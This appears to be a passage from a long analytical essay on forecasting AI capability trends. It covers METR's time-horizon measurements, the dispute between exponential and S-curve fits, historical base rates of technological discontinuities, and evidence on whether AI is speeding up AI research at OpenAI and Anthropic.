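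The doubling time still moved by less than 10 per cent, because an error shared by all the tasks shifts the whole line without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would produce such an error. Suppose the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks. The slower group would need 16 hours for the long tasks. A measured rise in the horizon from one hour to eight would then be four doublings instead of three, and the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

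METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated the rest. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, the error most affects the results for the latest models, which determine the recent slope.

### Coding tests and ordinary work

METR's tasks are mostly about software, but its follow-up study found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly in length. METR says a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do every two-hour intellectual task. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

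However, in some fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding video. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of workplace tasks. A model can still improve in such a field, but its time horizon would be a poor measure of its progress.

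Another problem is that METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic checks. Most jobs have neither, and they often involve dealing with other people. METR acknowledges this, and found that models did worse on messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work. In a study listed among METR's notes, software maintainers said they would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests.

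*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is far wider inside AI companies. It compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI with time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes. The paper also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict.

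These discrepancies are serious, but the comparison is with values inferred from another index, not with METR's own measurements. An 80 per cent horizon also depends heavily on whether every task is possible, an objection Naam lists among the criticisms of the argument. If 15 per cent of the requests inside a company are impossible, a model must succeed on 94 per cent of the possible ones to succeed on 80 per cent overall. On GPT-5's curve, that would shorten the 80 per cent horizon from 25 minutes to less than five. Impossible requests could therefore account for a factor of five, but not for the whole factor of 33.

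METR has responded to these criticisms mainly by changing its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks in the November update that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

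In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Given these results, it isn't safe to assume that an AI with a 40-hour horizon can replace an employee for a week. The results are weaker evidence about how long that ability will take to arrive. METR can plot a trend because it has measured many models over several years, whereas a first result on a new kind of task shows only the current level. "No useful evaluations" is also a score of zero, and a zero on any benchmark doesn't show how far away success is.

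The trend could understate progress on some long jobs. In early 2026 Cotra pointed to AI agents that had written a web browser or a compiler, or moved a large game to new software, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The agents' work was imperfect, but better than a naive reading of their measured horizons would suggest. All of these jobs had very precise specifications, which makes them closer to METR's tasks than to ordinary office work.

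### Above sixteen hours

METR issued its 16-hour warning with its May 2026 result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The longest tasks in the set took about 30 hours, and there were fewer and fewer tasks that models still failed. Cotra counted 19 software-engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, and four of those reliably.

GPT-5's curve shows why the estimates become so uncertain. Suppose two models both have GPT-5's slope, but one has a horizon of 40 hours and the other 80. On a set of 31 eight-hour tasks, the first should complete about 24 and the second about 27. Doubling the horizon adds only two or three completed tasks, and chance could easily produce a difference that large.

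Running each model more often would narrow the intervals very little, because repeated attempts at a task usually give the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a system attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the 60 per cent or so they would expect if attempts were independent. Only adding more long tasks can narrow the intervals much. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

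Long tasks are slow and expensive to prepare. To time four people on each of 30 hundred-hour tasks, METR would need 12,000 hours of professional work, about six years for one person. It could hire many people at once, but timing a month-long task would still take at least a month. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR needed to build much longer ones as models improved. If it starts building them only once models can complete the longest existing tasks, the trend will continue while nobody can measure it properly.

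That happened in 2026, when METR's updated plot came out six and a half months after Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the old plot. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about 3.5-fold over such a period. People who relied on the plot for warning learned of that growth all at once when the update appeared.

Even perfect measurements up to 30 hours would not show how quickly models will move on to longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that beyond that range difficulty may level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply. If month-long tasks are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, a small improvement could take the horizon from a week to a month. If they are much harder, the horizon could stay near a week for a long time while models keep improving.

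## How can the same data look exponential to one analyst and S-shaped to another?

An exponential and the early part of an S-curve are so alike that which one fits better can depend on an analyst's smaller choices, such as how to count errors, which systems to include, where to start and what scale to use. For example, in February 2026 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that growth might soon flatten. Two months later Epoch AI analysed a slightly newer version of the same series and found that growth had sped up.

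### An S-curve through METR's points

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve,

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ1 × d + δ2))),

where h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ1 and δ2 set the steepness and position. A logistic curve rises fastest at its inflection point, where it has reached exactly half its ceiling. Ge and colleagues put that point at 6 June 2025, so on their curve the fastest growth was already over. METR had tried the same kind of curve on earlier data and found an inflection far in the future.

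The S-curve's mean squared error was 27 squared minutes, against 340 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives typical misses of about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components, a base ability and a reasoning ability that multiplies it:

h = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning).

The reasoning term is zero for models not trained to reason. With an S-curve for each component, the base ability passed its inflection in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. On this account, developers first got exponential growth from more data and larger models, and reasoning took over just as that became too expensive. Without another breakthrough of similar size, progress would level off.

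They said they wanted only to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, repeats that they are not offering a rigorous forecast, but its full title states flatly that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

The gap between 27 and 340 is poor evidence about the shape of the trend. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve by minimising squared error in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Scoring both in minutes favours the S-curve, and Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fair.

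Measuring errors in squared minutes gives the same mistakes very different weights from measuring them in squared doublings. Suppose a curve puts GPT-4's horizon at 10.8 minutes instead of the measured 5.4, and GPT-5's at 10 per cent above the measured 137 minutes. In squared minutes, the errors are 29 and 188, so the 10 per cent error on GPT-5 counts about six times as much as the twofold error on GPT-4. In squared doublings, they are 1 and 0.02, so the GPT-4 error counts about fifty times as much as the GPT-5 error.

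A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the few longest horizons, and we can estimate the S-curve that results. According to tdo, o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes and Grok 4 a horizon of 110. They were released on either side of the inflection date, so the curve must pass through roughly 103 minutes there, and its ceiling is twice that, about 206 minutes or three and a half hours. The rise from o3 to GPT-5, released 16 weeks later, implies that the early part of the curve doubles about every 90 days.

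Extended backwards, that curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 23 seconds, a fourteenth of the measured value. It gives GPT-2 about a quarter of a millisecond, while METR measured about two seconds. These misses add only about 25 to a total squared error of 410. The S-curve fits 2025 closely because the models from before 2023 barely affect the fit.

Counting in doublings also has a drawback, since GPT-2's two seconds then matter as much as GPT-5's two hours, and very old models affect the recent slope. It is still the better choice here because the measurement errors scale with the measurements. METR (2026) estimates that the uncertainty from its particular mix of tasks is often a factor of two in either direction. That could mean an error of five minutes for GPT-4 and more than two hours for GPT-5. Least squares in minutes therefore gives the most influence to the measurements with the largest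 errors.

Another result from Ge and colleagues confirms that the error figures are little guide to the curve's shape. They tried the two-component model with exponentials in place of S-curves. This version includes a single exponential as a special case (set γ2 to zero), so it could not fit worse than METR's curve if both were fitted to the same target. But its error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's. Its error was higher because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-component models to the pass or fail results on individual tasks, then scored them on horizons.

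METR's measure of fit doesn't prove that the trend is exponential either. Its straight line accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but the horizons cover about twelve doublings, and almost any curve that kept rising over that range would account for most of the variation.

### The ceiling and the models that followed

On the same tasks, METR measured 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which is above the S-curve's ceiling of three and a half hours. METR added that result to its public page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. The confidence interval ran from less than two hours to more than 20, so the result did not rule out the ceiling, but it does show that the fit was fragile. The S-curve would have predicted about 2.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and including that one model would have raised the mean squared error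 from 27 to about 1,000. Refitting the curve would then have raised the ceiling and moved the inflection to a later date.

Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours. That figure comes from the enlarged task set, which had raised the estimate for o3 by 25 per cent and the estimate for GPT-5 by 57 per cent. Raising the ceiling by the same percentages puts it at between 4.3 and 5.4 hours. By November, according to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, seven to nine times the adjusted ceiling.

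Ge and colleagues based their longer forecast on the two-component model, so it deserves a separate test. They report that it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. A seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5 gives a horizon of roughly six hours in June 2026, when reasoning should be halfway to its ceiling and the base ability past halfway. Each could then at most double, so the horizon could at most quadruple, to about 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week also exceeds this generous limit, though the change of tasks might explain part of the excess.

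A defender of the model could reply that 2026 brought another breakthrough. The model would then still describe the past, but it would be of little use for forecasting unless someone can predict when breakthroughs will come.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists S-curves that forecasters saw too early, beginning with Ge and colleagues' curve. Next are official projections of solar power, which year after year expected installations to level off while they kept growing, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. Because the list includes only failures, it doesn't show how often such predictions fail. The same post has a good example of a ceiling that did arrive. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody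 had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Ge and colleagues expect AI to follow the same pattern.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see early

Some algebra shows how late an S-curve reveals its ceiling. Let M be the ceiling, k the early growth rate and t0 the date of the inflection, and write x for e^(k(t − t0)). The logistic curve is then

y = M × x / (1 + x).

Long before the inflection x is tiny, so y is almost equal to M × x, which is a pure exponential. Dividing the curve by this exponential gives

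y / (M × x) = 1 / (1 + x) = 1 − y/M.

The logistic curve therefore falls below the exponential that matches its early growth by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10 per cent below the exponential at a tenth of the ceiling and 50 per cent below at half the ceiling. The table uses a ceiling of 1,000 hours and an early doubling time of seven months.

| Share of ceiling reached | Horizon on the S-curve | Horizon on the early exponential | Time from the inflection |
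|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 hours | 53 hours | 30 months before |
| 10% | 100 hours | 111 hours | 22 months before |
| 25% | 250 hours | 333 hours | 11 months before |
| 50% | 500 hours | 1,000 hours | 0 |
| 75% | 750 hours | 3,000 hours | 11 months after |

If a measurement can be wrong by a factor of two, the gap between an exponential and an S-curve stays within that error until the S-curve is halfway to its ceiling, when only one doubling is left. The same error can also falsely suggest a slowdown, because a model on the exponential whose horizon is measured at half its true value looks just like a model at the midpoint of the S-curve.

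Halfway is only a rough rule. Errors that affect every model equally don't hide a bend, and averaging over several models reduces other errors. But analysts have to estimate the early exponential from the data, and if they include points that have already begun to fall below it, their line will be too shallow and the gap will look smaller.

The doubling time can give an earlier sign. On a logistic curve the growth rate is k × (1 − y/M), so it falls steadily as y rises toward the ceiling M. A quarter of the way to the ceiling, a doubling time that started at seven months has become 9.3 months. The growth rate of several S-curves multiplied together also falls, because it is the sum of their individual growth rates, which are all falling. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. The product grows fastest before the first inflection, then more and more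 slowly, and levels off after the last.

METR's series has sped up instead, with a shorter doubling time since 2023 than since 2019. Unlike a smooth S-curve through the whole history, Ge and colleagues' fitted model can allow for one speed-up, because its reasoning term takes effect only when reasoning models appear.

When the data don't reveal how soon growth will level off, Astral Codex Ten suggests using Lindy's Law as a default and expecting a trend you don't understand to last about as long again as it already has. If the trend in AI began in 2019, the median forecast in 2026 is another seven years, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22 per cent. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who assumes that growth must level off soon, but it depends on the starting date. If the current trend began when the pace changed in 2024, it is two years old in 2026, and the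 chance that it ends within two more years is 50 per cent.

### Eight curves and four measures

Analysts more commonly choose between shapes by testing how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Epoch AI did this in April 2026, comparing eight curves on each of four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

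| Curve | What it would mean for the time horizon |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Exponential growth at a single rate |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Exponential growth at two rates, with a possible jump |
| A line with at most one break | Exponential growth that may change pace once |
| A line with an added t × ln(t) term | A doubling time that shrinks slowly |
| Quadratic | A growth rate that rises by the same amount each year |
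| Power law with an exponent above 1 | A growth rate that keeps rising |
| Exponential | A growth rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | An infinite horizon at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the AI models released up to some date and measured its forecast error on those released in the following six months. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the test, as a forecaster might update after each release. Ge and colleagues had scored their curves only on the data used to fit them, which gives a flexible curve a better score for fitting noise.

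On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, but that index includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

Epoch AI also tested each winning curve by removing one model at a time, or a tenth of the data when it was working with daily values. It counted as nearly tied any rival that beat the winner in at least 5 per cent of these trials. Several accelerating curves held up in this test.

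Near-ties between forecasts are unsurprising over six months. Suppose the horizon doubles every 131 days, and compare steady growth with growth whose rate rises by a fifth of its starting value each year. After six months, the two forecasts differ by 5 per cent, which is too little to detect with errors of a factor of two. A six-month test therefore can't distinguish them, even though they differ almost sixfold after three years.

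The line with a break and the pair of lines could both have shown a slowdown, but they showed growth speeding up. This is good evidence that growth had not slowed by April 2026. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the comparison could not show whether there is one further up.

### Which models and which years

Epoch AI and METR usually keep only models that did better than every earlier one. This is a sensible way to track what the best systems can do, but it also selects lucky measurements. Suppose ten equally capable models came out one after another, each with an independent measurement error of up to a factor of two. The record would rise by about 70 per cent on average without any progress. In practice the rise should be smaller, because all the models are tested on the same tasks and share much of the error. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with all the main numbered releases from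 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including those that set no record, and reached the same broad conclusions.

Changing the first year of the data can have a larger effect, and the choice is easy to overlook once someone else uses the result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the time horizon's growth rate as an input to an economic model. It takes METR's figure for models since 2023, about sevenfold a year, and tests values from roughly fivefold to elevenfold. The full series since 2019 gives 3.6-fold growth a year, below that range. Recent data may well be the better guide, but readers would have to trace the input to learn that the longer record doesn't support it.

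Placing a breakpoint after looking at the graph is riskier still. Suppose growth is perfectly steady and an analyst tests ten possible dates for a break, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the analyst would have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one false break. Tests on neighbouring dates overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

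Such a break can still be real. *METR time horizons* recalls that METR's first report noted, based on only six data points, that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024. The evidence was weak at the time, but later models confirmed the shorter doubling time.

One graph can also support several readings of a break in the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a METR graph of scores for Anthropic's public and unreleased models, first without trend lines, then with public models only, then with only one family of models. dprkay thought the points looked like a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a steeper slope fits well too. A reader who sees only the version with a trend line may not notice that so few points allow other readings.

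### Straight lines on log-log paper

A power law is a straight line on a log-log plot, but many other curves look nearly straight there too. In 2009 the statisticians Clauset, Shalizi and Newman examined 24 data sets, including city sizes and the intensity of wars, that earlier researchers had suspected of following power laws. They warned that a straight line on such a plot is necessary for a power law but far from sufficient, and that fitting the line by ordinary least squares can give badly wrong exponents. Under stricter tests, some of the 24 remained plausible power laws and others did not.

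An exponential and a power law can be hard to tell apart when fitted to a few years of data. Suppose a horizon doubles every seven months from 2019 to 2026. A power law through the same two endpoints, with time measured in years since 2000, has an exponent of about 27. Over those seven years the two curves never differ by more than 39 per cent, although the horizon grows about 4,000-fold. By 2030, however, the exponential is 2.6 times as high as the power law. The choice of 2000 as the starting year is arbitrary, and a different year would change both the exponent and the power law's forecast.

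### One formula, two fits

Analysts can fit the same formula to the same data and still estimate different parameters. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published with the Chinchilla model. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered the data points from a published graph.

The published formula fit those points poorly. Its confidence intervals were also too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that intervals that narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The refit raised the estimated loss of a perfect predictor from 1.69 to 1.82 and the estimated exponent for training data from 0.28 to 0.37.

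These corrections change the forecast, though they look small. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above the floor by the original formula and 0.16 above it by the refit, so larger models had about a third less room to improve. Halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data would take 12 times as much data by the original formula and 7 times as much by the refit. The advice to increase data and model size together still held, because the refit agreed with two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues had used.

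### Is there a scale with equal units?

In all these disputes, both sides assume that the vertical axis measures ability in equal steps. Some critics of the graphs argue that no available scale does this, and that nobody can therefore tell whether ability itself is growing exponentially.

Hours are a poor unit of ability. METR's time-horizon estimate rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to hours, that single update would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5.

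The same results look different when plotted as the share of tasks a model completes. METR's roughly 230 tasks range in length from one second to more than 20 hours, which is about 16 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would add about 6 percentage points to the score. Scores that rose 6 points every seven months would then form a straight line, even though the horizon was growing exponentially.

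The critics have reason to prefer the straight line, because a less skilled person tends to take some multiple of the time a more skilled person needs. Equal steps in difficulty therefore multiply the time a task takes, so the exponential in METR's graph may partly reflect how human working times increase as tasks get harder.

The ECI does not settle the matter, because its nearly straight lines depend on assuming that scores on every benchmark rise with ability along the same kind of S-curve, differing only in position and steepness. A different curve might fit the scores equally well but stretch parts of the scale. Benchmark designers also build new tests to separate the newest models, so a change in the kind of test can look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

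Whether a trend shows a break can even depend on which measure is plotted. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of a METR research note, reports that OpenAI's pretraining losses show a break while the ECI and METR's index do not. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output.

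The critics are right that whether progress looks exponential depends on both the models' ability and the scale used to measure it. The ranking of the models is much more reliable than the sizes of the gaps between them, because a model that does better on one sensible scale usually does better on the others. The gap sizes are largely a matter of convention.

### Can a practical threshold rescue the forecast?

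People who need warning can reply that they want to know when an AI system will be able to do a particular task, such as complete a month-long software project, and changing the units on the axis does not change that date.

The reply is correct about the date but not about the forecast. Suppose the best model's horizon was 5 hours seven months ago and is 10 hours now. One forecaster draws a straight line through the hours, and a second forecaster draws one through their logarithms.

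| Threshold | Straight line in logarithms | Straight line in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1.8 months | 2.8 months |
| 20 hours | 7 months | 14 months |
| 167 hours | 28 months | 220 months |

The forecasters disagree by a month about the 12-hour task and by sixteen years about the month-long task. A smooth change of scale hardly bends a short stretch of a curve, so using a practical threshold solves most of the problem when the threshold is just above what systems can already do. Over four doublings, the choice of scale matters as much as it did before. A straight line in hours is an extreme choice, and METR's historical data count strongly against it, but nobody has data from beyond the current record to show on which scale the trend will stay straight.

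A forecaster must also measure the ability that matters. Naam found a 33-fold gap between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's internal figure. If that gap stayed constant, it would only delay the threshold by five doublings, or 18 months at a 3.6-month doubling time. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the delay would grow too. Measures such as revenue or unemployment avoid this problem because people care about them directly, but they may change only after companies start using an ability.

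The best way to use a practical threshold is therefore to test for it repeatedly, with tasks as close as possible to the real one, and to forecast only one or two doublings ahead.

### A checklist for a fitted trend

- **Errors:** Did the analyst count errors in the form in which the measurements are uncertain? Horizons that may be wrong by a factor of two call for a fit in logarithms.
- **Old points:** Does the curve pass near the early data as well as the latest? If not, find out why the early data shouldn't count.
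- **Rivals:** Did the comparison include curves that slow down and curves that speed up?
- **Prediction:** How well did the curve forecast data that the analyst had not used, and over how long a period?
- **Selection:** Does the shape stay the same with a different first year, without the newest point, and with models that set no record?
- **Breaks:** Did anyone name the date of the break before looking at the graph?
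- **Ceiling:** What number does the curve level off at, and has any system already passed it?
- **Distance:** How many doublings separate the best measured system from the threshold, and would another reasonable scale give a similar date?

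## Can a trend speed up without notice?

A trend can speed up for most of a year before outsiders find out, as the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss did in 2026. How much this matters depends on how often trends break and whether one speed-up makes another more likely.

### How often past technologies jumped

The best base rates come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what people would have expected by extrapolation, and measures its size in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress made in five years, so it is a discontinuity of 95 years. A discontinuity is large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if it departs clearly from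 a well-established trend.

The researchers examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis. (*Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace's 2020 summary of the project, counts 37.) Twenty trends had at least one jump that put them ten or more years ahead of the trend, and fifteen had one that put them a century ahead. Twelve had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events produced all of these. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

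The figure of 32 per cent (12 of 38 trends) is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. On average, only 1.4 per cent of new data points were large, robust discontinuities. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. These trends were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. For the contest, only two earlier years of results were available for comparison.

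Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, or a 145,000-fold increase. An AI system that went overnight from eight-hour tasks to year-long ones would be less than five years ahead of trend, so it would not count as even a moderate discontinuity. The absence of jumps in chess is therefore only mildly reassuring.

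Some of the trends also changed pace, which matters more for warning time than a single jump does.

| Trend | Pace before | Pace after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 |
| Airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Books produced in Western Europe | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | 2.4 |

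A trend can speed up with or without a sudden jump. The airspeed record began to rise faster in 1956, when a flight by the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft put it 19 years ahead of trend. The first jet-propelled car caused no such jump in the land speed record, but soon afterwards the record was rising 91 times as fast as before. Anyone watching only for a jump would have missed the start of the faster trend in land speed.

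### OpenAI's loss history

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. In their analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means that the probability a model typically gave to the correct next token grew by 2 per cent a year before the change and by 17 per cent a year after it. The second slope is 7.1 times as steep as the first, but Techkoll reports that METR gets ratios from four to ten when it fits the trend in other ways.

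The new slope greatly shortens any warning based on loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" to appear as log-perplexity enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.70 but admits to not knowing what they will be. OpenAI's models would cross that window in less than seven weeks at the new pace, compared with eleven months at the old one.

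### Why did the loss fall faster?

The dates fit poorly with the most worrying explanation, which is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up. dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining research take three to six months to appear in a finished model, so AI would have had to be speeding up OpenAI's pretraining research by the autumn of 2025. The OpenAI researchers who use AI most doubled their spending on it in the summer of 2026, well after the break.

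The main rival explanation is a backlog of unused improvements. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements that had built up, and then used its spare computing power for a few larger runs in quick succession. gw considers this the default explanation, to be replaced only by one that fits the evidence better, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

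Since GPT-3.5, the loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.045 a year. Steady research at that pace would produce a graph like OpenAI's if the company could not use its results for a couple of years and then used them all at once. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had a loss similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. This supports the explanation, because it means some of the fall in 2026 only returned the loss to a level that one large model had already reached.

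Larger training runs alone could account for much of the fall. Nine months at the new pace would take the loss from, say, 0.82 to 0.70. With the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling laws, that requires about 24 times as much compute, or roughly two years of growth at fivefold a year. This is only a plausibility check, because the exponent comes from a different kind of text and the formula sets no floor on the loss.

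A measurement artefact probably explains less. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for that. If the new method turns a passage of 100 tokens into 95, the loss per token rises from 0.80 to 0.84 even when the model predicts the passage exactly as well as before. That would hide almost two years of improvement at the old pace, making the early slope too shallow and the sevenfold ratio too large. But the switch happened in 2024, so it cannot have caused a fall in 2026.

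Anthropic's figures also support the backlog explanation, because the company had no long stall and its break was milder than OpenAI's. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026 in response to OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies' loss values cannot be compared, because the companies used different test data and Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss on each token.

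The backlog and the larger runs are the best-supported causes of OpenAI's break, though AI may also have helped. The loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog runs out, but if AI is speeding up research, it should keep falling at the new pace or faster.

### Why ability indices broke at other dates

Ability indices sped up long before OpenAI's loss did. The ECI sped up in April 2024, and Epoch AI found a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Neither the ECI nor METR's combined index, the METR Capability Index, shows a break in early 2026, when the loss started to fall quickly.

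By Lorica's figures, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the ECI and o3 scored 149. At the pace Epoch AI found for models without a reasoning stage, that gain would have taken almost four years, but the two models came out less than a year apart. Reinforcement learning had taught o3 to make good use of a long answer, which pretraining loss does not measure.

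METR researchers proposed a more general version of this explanation on 5 December 2026, in a note they describe as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's reports. They suggest that an index score depends on both how well the base model predicts text and how much the finished model gains from writing more tokens before it answers. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between the two. Because the tests behind both indices let models write as much as is useful, scores can rise quickly while the loss stays the same.

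This explains 2024 better than it explains 2026. Suppose the ECI had been gaining 14 points a year, 2 from lower loss and 12 from better use of tokens. When the loss started to fall seven times as fast, its contribution would have grown to 14 points a year and the total to 26. After nine months the index would have been 9 points above its old line, which is hard to miss, but no break appeared. Progress in using tokens may have slowed at about the same time, or lower loss may add less to test scores than this example assumes. A record covering all companies also may not show OpenAI's improvement because another company's models were in the lead.

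### Inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to confidential material, including scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main measurement in its title. METR's broader judgement, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

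METR guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is the result if the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.7). Converting the ends of METR's interval in the same way gives 1.2 and 2.4. A 1.2-fold speed-up would be a useful productivity gain, while a 2.4-fold speed-up would mean that AI was already contributing more to the pace of progress than everything that drove it before.

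Readers cannot check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe most of what Anthropic removed. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

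Some of the published evidence also points to other causes. dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and that one preferred an explanation that appears only as a "redacted non-AI factor". However, METR was confident that the company's training compute had not started to grow faster.

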